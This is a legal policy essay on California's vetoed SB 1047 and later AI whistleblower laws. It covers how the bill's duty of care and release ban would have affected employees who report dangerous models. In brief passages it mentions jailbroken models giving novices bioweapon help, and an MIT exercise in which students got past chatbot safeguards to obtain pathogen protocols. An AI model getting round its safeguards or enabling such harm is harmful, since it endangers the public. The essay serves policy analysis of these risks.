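SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have given developers of the largest AI models a legal duty to protect the public from catastrophes. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it that February. The Assembly passed it on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no court ever interpreted it. The bill's whistleblower section would have protected some reports of danger whether or not the developer had breached its duty. The duty therefore mattered only for some reports, which can be identified from the enrolled text, the version both houses passed.

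### The duty of care and the ban on release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so the duty was meant for the next generation of models.

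The bill dealt only with critical harm. It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

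Section 22603 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. The same steps would have applied before the developer itself used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

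Section 22603(c) would have banned the release or use of a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer who tried every sensible safeguard would arguably have taken reasonable care, but would still have violated the section by releasing a model that a patient user could get to design a pathogen. Like the OSH Act's general duty clause, the ban focused on the dangerous condition rather than the company's efforts. An earlier draft told developers to "refrain" from such releases, but the committee rewrote it because the word might have required them only to try their best.

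Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol, on paper and in practice, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models;
4. how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

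All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have had a good protocol and still lost.

Only the Attorney General could have sued over a breach of the duty. From 2026 he could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. By comparison, the Labor Department proposed a $70,000 fine after a whale killed a SeaWorld trainer. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

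### How the duty compares with the OSH Act's clause

The OSH Act's clause protects an employer's own workers, while SB 1047's duty covered anyone a critical harm might kill or injure. It would therefore have helped an engineer who feared an epidemic among people outside the company. But the bill covered only catastrophes, whereas a loader that might kill one foreman is enough for an OSHA citation. Its clause on cyberattacks was narrower still, because it defined critical infrastructure by the effects that losing it would have in California.

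OSHA must also prove that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard. SB 1047 had no such requirement. A developer would have had to test for dangerous abilities before release even if nobody suspected them, much as the Clean Air Act requires chemical companies to identify their hazards. An employee could therefore have reported a skipped assessment as a violation in itself.

The risk did have to be "unreasonable", so a developer could have argued that the model's benefits justified it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a disputed view among scholars that conduct is negligent if the probability of a harm times its size, P × L, exceeds the expected benefit, B. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of enabling an epidemic that kills a million people. P × L is then 100 expected deaths, which the developer would weigh against the medical research that the model speeds up.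 The article warns against presuming that developers can predict benefits accurately when their lawyers will also argue that they could not have predicted the harm. This problem is serious because the company would supply most of the figures for both harm and benefit. The bill prescribed no formula, so a court would have had to decide how much weight the benefits deserved.

To prove a violation of the OSH Act's clause, the government must name a workable measure that would have reduced the hazard. The Attorney General would have faced a similar task under SB 1047's duty of care, since showing that a developer was careless usually means showing what a careful one would have done. Naming a measure would have been easier under the release ban, because a developer can always keep a model off the market, though that could mean writing off the $100 million or more it had spent on training. Judge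 Wright thought the OSH Act's clause did not require measures that would clearly threaten an employer's survival. SB 1047 had no such exception, though a court might have considered the cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

The biggest difference is in who causes the harm. TCP Specialists did not have to repair the corroded pipe at the Texas gas well because other companies controlled it. With AI, the person who causes the harm may well be a criminal the developer has never heard of. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that a developer in an ordinary negligence case might argue that the crime was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation. SB 1047 addressed this argument by covering harms that a model "materially enabled" as well as those it caused.

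Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that a developer would not have materially enabled a crime if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, wanted major changes to the bill but argued in a letter that July that developers owe a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. It reasoned that a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from planning an attack on its machine, but a developer can in principle train a model not to help.

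The bill would also have required a developer to explain in its protocol how its tests dealt with later changes by other people, such as fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could vouch for a model after much fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (chunks of text), and the company said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behavior. This is a problem for developers who publish their models for anyone to modify. The requirement would have given their employees something specific to report if the company had tested the model only in its original form.

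### Which reports section 22607 protected

Section 22607 would have barred developers of covered models and their contractors from punishing employees for giving certain information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe the information indicated either that the developer was violating section 22603 (the noncompliance clause) or that an AI model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (the danger clause). The danger clause would have protected employees "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

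The danger clause was a late addition. Wiener told an Assembly hearing that whistleblower protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. But in June 2024 they still covered only reports of noncompliance, so an employee reporting a danger would have had to rely entirely on the duty of care. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that legislators widened the protections on the Assembly committee's recommendation, soon after AI employees published their open letter on a right to warn. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said protection should extend beyond known risks because AI might cause harms nobody could yet predict.

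With the danger clause in place, the duty added little protection for an employee who warned the Attorney General about a covered model on the market, because the clause and the release ban had almost the same test. The duty would have mattered much more to an employee who told someone else. Section 22607 forbade retaliation only for reports to the two state officials, but Labor Code section 1102.5 would have protected reports to a manager or a federal agency if the employee reasonably thought the company was violating section 22603, a state statute.

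The bill required developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company had to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, keep the records for seven years, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors whom the reports did not implicate. But the channel was mainly for reporting violations of section 22603 or another law and misleading statements about the protocol. Employees could also use it if they believed that the company had "failed to disclose known risks to employees". That phrase might mean risks to employees themselves, or any known risk that the company had not told them about. Under the second reading, an engineer who thought a lawful model was dangerous could have used the channel only if the company had kept the danger from its staff.

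The duty would also have improved an employee's remedies. Under section 22607, an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order, but the bill did not expressly let employees sue for damages. Section 1102.5 does, if the employee's report concerned a violation. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials also depends on a suspected violation of law, so an engineer who gave the Attorney General confidential test results would have been safer if releasing the model broke a statute.

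Section 22607 was broader than section 1102.5 in one respect, because it counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm as employees. An outside biologist hired to test a model could therefore have used the danger clause. Anthropic pointed out that the Labor Code's existing protections extend only to employees, so the duty of care would probably have done little for the biologist.

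The danger clause would have protected a person who reported a lawful danger, but it would not have given the Attorney General anything to enforce. He could have publicized the complaint, with confidential and dangerous details removed, or sent it to the governor. He could have stopped a release under SB 1047 only for a violation of section 22603.

### A model that helps a bioweapons maker

An example from the Institute for Law & AI shows how these provisions fit together. An employee tells the government that a company has released a model that can help someone make a bioweapon. Suppose the company spent $150 million on computing power to train the model and used more than 10^26 operations. An engineer's tests show that, after some jailbreaking, the model gives a novice detailed and accurate help with growing and spreading a deadly virus. Her manager reads the results, and the company releases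 the model anyway.

If SB 1047 had been in force, the release would probably have violated section 22603(c). The company might also have breached its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards, and if its protocol forbade releasing a model with such results, it would have breached its duty to follow the protocol. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release. He could also have sought a penalty of up to $15 million if he could show an imminent risk or threat to public safety, but the company would have disputed that there was one because nobody had yet misused the model.

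Both clauses of section 22607 would have protected the engineer if she had told the Attorney General. If she had objected only to her manager, she would have relied on section 1102.5, on the ground that she reasonably thought the company was breaking section 22603. Without the duty of care, neither section would have protected her objection to her manager unless the release broke another law.

The company's best defense would have been that a criminal could find the same instructions elsewhere. The bill excluded harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. Before the August amendments, the exclusion did not mention an ordinary person, so a company might have pointed to papers that only a virologist could find and understand. Calvin explained that under the new wording, a model that combined obscure virology papers into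 a usable plan could still enable a critical harm. The exclusion was part of the definition of critical harm, so it limited the danger clause as well as the duty. The engineer could have strengthened her case by comparing what novices could do with the model and with a search engine.

Suppose the company spent only $40 million, below the threshold for a covered model, on a specialized biology model that gave equally dangerous help. The duty and the release ban would not have applied. If the company had also developed a covered model, the danger clause would still have protected the engineer's report to the Attorney General, because that clause included models that were not covered. But she could not have used section 1102.5 without pointing to another law, and the Attorney General could not have used SB 1047 to stop the release.

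Even the danger clause would have protected her only if the company had developed a covered model or was a contractor to a company that had. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi told smaller developers that only some of the law's whistleblower protections would apply to them. Those protections were narrower than this suggests, because section 22607 bound only developers of covered models and their contractors.

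The Institute for Law & AI also imagines a model that gives very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not list explosives, but it had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity, and an attack that could kill hundreds of people might well have qualified. Anthropic had asked the legislature to remove the catch-all because it was vague. Without it, an engineer who reported such a model would have had no protection under section 22607 unless she could point to some other breach of section 22603. Even with the catch-all, a model that helped someone poison a family would not have qualified. The bill did not say how many deaths counted as mass casualties, so an employee who feared an attack that might kill a dozen people would have had to guess whether it qualified.

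The company's own specialists might conclude that a novice could follow the virus instructions, while outside virologists argue that the work takes years of laboratory practice. A class exercise at MIT produced evidence open to this kind of dispute. Students tested whether chatbots could help people without special training cause a pandemic. Within an hour, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they had got around the safeguards, identified four possible pathogens and obtained detailed protocols. The exercise is good evidence that chatbots would give a novice a plan, but it did not test whether a novice could carry it out.

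The disagreement might have defeated a lawsuit by the Attorney General, who would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. It would have weakened the engineer's retaliation claim less, because she needed only reasonable cause to believe that her information indicated such a risk. The agreement of competent experts would have been strong evidence that she had reasonable cause. She could also have avoided the dispute by reporting something simpler, such as the company's failure to run a test that its protocol required.

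The table shows the position in each case if no other law applied.

| What the engineer reported | Whom she told | Protection under section 22607 | Protection under section 1102.5, because of the duty | Attorney General could enforce SB 1047's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous covered model, released | Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous covered model, released | Her manager only | No | Yes | Yes, if he found out |
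| Dangerous covered model, released | A federal agency | No | Yes | Yes, if he found out |
| Dangerous smaller model from a covered-model developer | Attorney General | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous smaller model from any other company | Attorney General | No | No | No |
| Model that could enable only a lesser harm | Attorney General | No | No | No |

### Whether "reasonable care" was too vague

More than 130 startup founders and the startup investor Y Combinator warned in a letter that the bill's "vague language" could destroy California's technology industry, according to The Markup. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill's requirements vague and impossible to navigate. The industry group was criticizing an earlier draft, and the legislature later changed some of the provisions that supported this complaint.

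An earlier version of the bill let developers avoid most of its requirements by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the Assembly committee removed the provision in June. But a developer's protocol still had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued that nobody can be certain a frontier model "cannot enable critical harm". *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real*, a newsletter article, agreed that certainty was impossible but argued that the amended bill required only reasonable care.

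Legislators made that change in the August 15 amendments. According to Calvin, they did so because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also the most common standard in existing liability law. The amendments added the list of factors, removed the penalty of perjury for false certificates, and dropped a proposed agency that would have overseen developers.

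Changing "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably made violations a little harder for employees to identify. Under the old wording, an engineer could have reported that the company had no good evidence that its model was safe, but under the new wording she would have had to say what the company should have done differently. She could still have reported that the company had not done the required tests, and the release ban did not depend on whether the company had been careful.

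Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that AI developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary liability law, so the bill largely clarified an existing standard. This is a good answer to developers who say the standard is unknowable, because other industries already operate under it. But it understates what the bill would have changed for employees. An ordinary negligence claim requires that someone has already been hurt. Under SB 1047, a dangerous release would itself have violated a statute, so an employee could have reported the violation before anyone was hurt.

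The protocol would also have made the duty more definite. A developer would have had to write it in objective terms, with enough detail for an outsider to easily tell whether the company was following it, and then follow it as written. The company's own rules would have worked much like specific standards, so an engineer could have reported that the company skipped a test it required without arguing about what a careful developer would do. The protocol would have been the kind of definite standard that New Jersey judges look for.

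Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the open letter, gave an example of such a breach. According to The Markup, he said that in 2022 Microsoft deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in violation of safety protocols. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly, but that seems unlikely under the enrolled text. Even in 2024 the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of the computing power required for coverage, so a 2022 model would almost certainly not have been covered, and its developer would have had no duty to follow a protocol for it. If OpenAI had developed no covered model, section 22607 would not have applied to it either.

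Written protocols can also be unclear. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on theirs, but the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the protocol to a product launch. In its July letter, Anthropic concluded that the state should mostly not judge developers' precautions until a catastrophe had happened. Before then, it wanted enforcement only against companies that had no protocol, did not follow or lied about the one they had, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. It also wanted to protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements or noncompliance with the company's protocol, because it feared spurious reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies.

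Anthropic had reason to worry about leaks, though section 22607 protected only reports to two state offices about extremely serious harms. But its proposal would have left out the employee who most needed protection. If a company's protocol was weak enough to allow the release of the bioweapons model, the engineer would have had no false statement or breach of the protocol to report. The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions but kept the danger clause and the release ban. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but it still thought the whistleblower protections were too broad. It also found the rules on mandatory audits, which had to cover the duty of "reasonable care", ambiguous enough to risk unnecessary enforcement before any harm had occurred, though it did not expect that result.

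The vagueness of "reasonable care" would have caused more trouble for companies, which need to know in advance what the standard requires, than for employees, who would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that a company had violated it.

### Whether anyone recognized the hazards

Another objection is that a general duty cannot work for AI because its worst dangers are still speculative. This would have been a strong argument under the OSH Act's clause in 2024. In July of that year, Anthropic, one of the companies most worried about the risks, wrote that most AI systems were not yet capable of catastrophic harm and that best practices in AI safety were still the subject of original research. An employee who reported that a typical model of the time might start an epidemic would have had little evidence.

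Developers had nevertheless recognized the general danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, which typically list the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the protections it will add if it finds them. But a general fear is weak evidence about a particular model. Similarly, a travel advisory for a whole region failed to persuade one judge that an assignment to Bahrain was dangerous.

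A developer's own tests can supply the missing detail. SeaWorld's incident reports helped prove that it had recognized the danger of its whales, and a test report describing how a model helped with a virus would be similar evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that safety logs and risk assessments give developers a duty to act on them. It compares them to the radios that courts expected tugboat operators to use for weather warnings, regardless of industry custom. SB 1047 did not require proof that a developer had recognized a hazard, but such records would have helped the Attorney General show that a release was careless. Keeping more candid records would normally put a company at a disadvantage, but the bill reduced this problem by requiring every developer of a covered model to test it and keep the results.

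Industry practice could also have helped a court decide what care was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes from government guidance and companies' voluntary commitments that the accepted standard for frontier developers includes thorough documentation of safety testing and a plan to halt unacceptably risky systems. It adds that many developers do not appear to have such a plan. If they were all equally careless, a comparison with competitors would have made each look acceptable. But the comparison was only one factor and not conclusive, so a court could still have found an industry-wide habit unreasonable.

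Earlier drafts relied more on recognized practices. One version, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, defined the relevant guidance to include safety practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts" in academia or nonprofit organizations. The enrolled bill required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from reputable standard-setting bodies. Developers and employees would therefore have had outside standards to consult, but the lack of an established practice would not by itself have excused a dangerous release.

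### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His main objection was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the largest ones.

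Newsom had a point, because the developer of the $40 million biology model would have had no duty under section 22603. The danger clause partly met his objection, since an employee of a large developer could have reported a smaller model. But he did not discuss the whistleblower section, and neither his message nor the bill offered much to employees of companies that made only small models.

He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is weaker. A covered model that only answered customers' questions would still have needed a protocol and audits, which is a real burden. But the duty of care concerned catastrophic risk, and a model that can help make a bioweapon is dangerous even if its developer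 sells it for customer service.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not say that "reasonable care" was too vague or that the bill protected too many whistleblowers. After the veto he convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener used their recommendations in SB 53, a narrower bill based on transparency that left out SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

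## What a duty of care adds where danger reports are already protected

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, some AI workers in California gained protection for reporting a dangerous model even if its release broke no law. Federal lawmakers have proposed similar but wider protection. Workers who have this protection don't need a duty of care to keep them from being fired for such a report. But a duty of care would still give an agency a rule to enforce, and a breach of it would give workers immunity for disclosing trade secrets and let them refuse an illegal order.

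### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 mentions due care only in its opening findings (reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), where the legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Findings create no duty, as the Mine Act's words about an operator's "primary responsibility" show, so a worker cannot report a careless release as a breach of this passage.

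The binding rules mostly require openness. They fall most heavily on large frontier developers, companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must follow that framework, so its own safety promises have become something like specific standards. It also breaks the law if it makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and any employee can report a violation under section 1102.5.

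But the company decides how strict those standards are. Its framework must describe its thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the statute sets no minimum for them. The engineer whose tests show that a model gives novices good instructions for growing a deadly virus probably has no violation of SB 53 to report if the framework allows the release and the company publishes an honest summary of the tests.

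She would have to rely on the danger clause, which protects reports that a frontier developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She could report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee authorized to investigate the problem, whereas SB 1047 would have protected only reports to two state offices. The clause also covers a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models.

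Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can use the danger clause. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear whether the definition covers everyone with some responsibility for information security or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models.

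SB 53 also excludes some disasters because of how they would happen. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model could, after some jailbreaking, carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so LawAI concludes that an attack directed by a person does not qualify, however large it is. The damage would also be far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, though an attack that crippled infrastructure might injure more than 50 people. A duty like SB 1047's would have left a similar gap because its cyberattack threshold was also high.

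### The federal bill's "failure to appropriately respond"

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law, and reports of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. The second category of reports resembles a general duty because it assumes that a company should deal adequately with serious dangers. But the bill only protects the reports. It would not make a poor response illegal or give an agency the power to order a better one.

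The phrase also brings back some of the uncertainty that danger-based protection is meant to remove. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, a double burden that they say no similar statute imposes. The company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. An engineer who is the first to notice a danger would also have no inadequate response to point to when she tells her manager, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

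The bill's reasonable-belief test would help if courts applied it to the company's response as well as to the danger. The engineer would then need only reasonable grounds for thinking that the company was doing too little. Gitau and colleagues would remove the phrase containing "appropriately", leaving the wording of the Whistleblower Protection Act, which courts have interpreted for decades. Removing it is safer, because a worker has to decide whether to speak before any court has explained what the word means.

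The bill is otherwise generous. It covers independent contractors, gives workers six years to bring a claim in most cases, and provides double back pay. But it does not clearly cover employees of outside organizations that test a developer's models. The omission may soon affect more people, because the White House's SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

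Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, and in August they still described it as a proposal. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats taking over the majority, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

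### The ban New York dropped, and the search for a federal duty

New York came close to enacting a duty like SB 1047's. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban and follows SB 53's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. New York workers lost less from the ban's removal than Californians did from Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects their reports of substantial and specific danger, whatever their job at the company.

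The federal duty of care that senators discussed in September 2026 would also have let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Rozen could not immediately determine which precautions would count as reasonable. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI because existing powers were enough. After the talks stalled, Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

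Other bills rely on regulators instead of a general duty. The FRONTIER Act has been before a House committee since July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Like SB 53, it would make large developers write, publish and follow their own frameworks, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for those frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). In early December, other members of Congress published the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model.

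In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The change would give developers a reason to be careful but would do little for a worker who wants to report a danger before anyone is hurt.

### One confidential report, with and without a duty

Suppose the engineer sends her virus results to California's Attorney General in confidence. Her file contains the prompts that defeated the safeguards, the model's answers and the company's scoring method, all of which the company treats as trade secrets. The company might fire her or sue her for disclosing them.

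If SB 53 is the only law that helps her and she is a covered employee, the company may not fire her for the report or use a nondisclosure agreement to stop her from making it. The final text forbids any "contract" that prevents protected reports, though the Institute for Law & AI had doubted that an earlier draft covered nondisclosure agreements. SB 53's whistleblower section, as FindLaw reprints it, lacks section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets.

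Her lawyer could argue that she therefore had no duty to the company to keep secrets from the Attorney General, and that suing her is itself retaliation. Both arguments are good, but she would have to win them in court against a company that can afford a long case. A California statute also might not block a claim under federal trade-secret law.

The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would settle the matter more clearly if it applied, because it rules out civil and criminal liability under both federal and state trade-secret law. But it covers only confidential disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She is reporting a release that, as far as she knows, breaks no law, so the immunity probably does not cover her, even if the model could kill many people.

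Suppose California also bans releases that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The engineer sends the same file to the same official, but this time she suspects a violation, so she is immune. She doesn't have to prove that the risk was unreasonable. She must keep the disclosure confidential, though, so sending a copy to a newspaper could still get her sued. She should also identify the suspected violation in her report, because the company could use the word "solely" to argue that she was really raising general worries about AI. The immunity would not excuse her if she had broken into files she had no permission to open.

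The duty would help an outside tester even more, because the trade-secret immunity covers any individual, including people whom SB 53 and the federal bill leave out. A tester employed by an auditing company could still lose work over a report to the Attorney General, but the developer could not win a trade-secret suit over it.

Sometimes the engineer can rely on a violation of SB 53 alone. If the company had published a misleading summary of the virus tests, the engineer could report that, and the immunity should cover the results that prove it. The duty of care makes a difference when the company has been open about its weak safeguards and has followed a weak framework.

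Congress could also solve the problem without creating a duty, by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to prohibit confidentiality agreements that discourage reports, but they do not suggest extending the immunity. Companies would object that danger is a looser test than lawbreaking and that employees would disclose more secrets. Bullock and Arnold worry that too broad a law would let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors, but they think the federal bill avoids this by limiting who may receive danger reports. A similar limit would suit a wider immunity.

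### Who could make the company act

Even if the engineer keeps her job and nobody sues her, the model may stay on the market. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless there is a violation, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The two state offices can pass her report to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other agencies, but this doesn't oblige the company to act.

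The Attorney General can sue over a violation of SB 53, but the remedies are limited. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. SB 53 also does not expressly let the Attorney General ask a court to halt a release, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed that.

A duty of care is only one way to fill this gap. Mine inspectors can order miners out of imminent danger without finding a violation, and the three federal bills would give the Commerce Department a comparable power over models. If one of them passed, a report of danger could lead the department to block a release even if the company had broken no rule. The senators' September proposal combined a duty with a power to block releases, and companies could have challenged those blocks in federal court, Stan reported. The combination makes sense because the government could block releases that pose urgent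 dangers and use the duty to penalize a company that took a serious risk, even if no harm followed.

### Refusing to release a dangerous model

Suppose the engineer's manager then tells her to prepare the model for release. Neither SB 53's whistleblower section nor the federal bill protects a refusal. Section 1102.5 does, but only if the task would lead to a violation of law. She could safely refuse to skip a test that the company's framework requires, but not to help release a model that the framework allows. A duty of care would let her refuse to help with the release as well.

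Refusing would be riskier for her than reporting. Section 1102.5 protects a refusal to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, but it does not repeat the reasonable-cause wording that applies to reports. A reasonable mistake may therefore not be enough to protect a refusal, and the tired truck driver has the same difficulty. Gitau and colleagues would add a right to refuse orders that a worker reasonably believes are illegal. Even then, the worker would need a law that the order might break, and a broad duty would supply one far more often than a company's own framework does.

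### Objections to relying on a duty

The most obvious objection to a duty of care is that workers would have to predict what a court will call reasonable. Gitau and colleagues expect that courts would take years to settle the meaning of "failure to appropriately respond", and "reasonable care" in AI development could take as long to define. Cautious workers may not report dangers in the meantime.

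Danger clauses can be uncertain too. LawAI worries that SB 53's threshold will discourage reports because nobody can calculate the exact harm from a new kind of risk, and a danger that seems likely to kill 49 people does not qualify. The wording "substantial and specific danger" is easier to use because it sets no number and courts have long applied it. If a statute contained both that wording and a duty of care, a worker could rely on either, and the vagueness of the duty would matter much less. That vagueness is a serious problem only if legislators enact the duty instead of protecting reports of danger.

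A duty of care would expose companies to more litigation. A court might need years to decide whether a release was reasonable, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. That delay is a good reason not to rely on a duty of care to prevent dangerous releases. It matters less for whistleblowers, because a retaliation case under section 1102.5 depends on whether the worker had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Regulators could also make the duty more definite over time. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and a worker could compare the company's conduct with those requirements.

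Some critics of the industry would find a general duty too lenient. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government because the groups did not trust companies to write their own. Under a bare duty of care, each company decides which precautions are reasonable until a regulator or court disagrees. The critics have a point, because a worker's report is much easier to make and check when a rule exists. A general duty is most useful for dangers that the rules have missed.

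A duty of care may also prompt too many reports, since almost any decision at an AI company could strike someone as careless. Each mistaken report to an official may reveal secrets and take up investigators' time. Bullock and Arnold offer some evidence that whistleblowers remain useful in heavily regulated industries. Between 2012 and mid-2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers. These awards show that many tips were valuable, but they don't show how many worthless tips the agency had to read.

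California should soon have better evidence about reports of AI dangers. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized annual information about the reports that covered employees make under SB 53. If there are very few, fears of too many reports will look exaggerated, though a low number could also mean that workers do not trust the protection. LawAI is concerned about whether the state can use the reports it gets, and wants the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to have access to specialized expertise.

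The burden on developers is a stronger objection. Bullock and Arnold favor whistleblower laws partly because they require so little of companies, which only have to refrain from punishing whistleblowers and can go on releasing products as before. A duty of care may require a company to run more tests, add safeguards or give up a release. Helping whistleblowers would not justify that burden. A legislature would need to believe that the danger itself calls for a duty, and could then count better reporting as an additional benefit.

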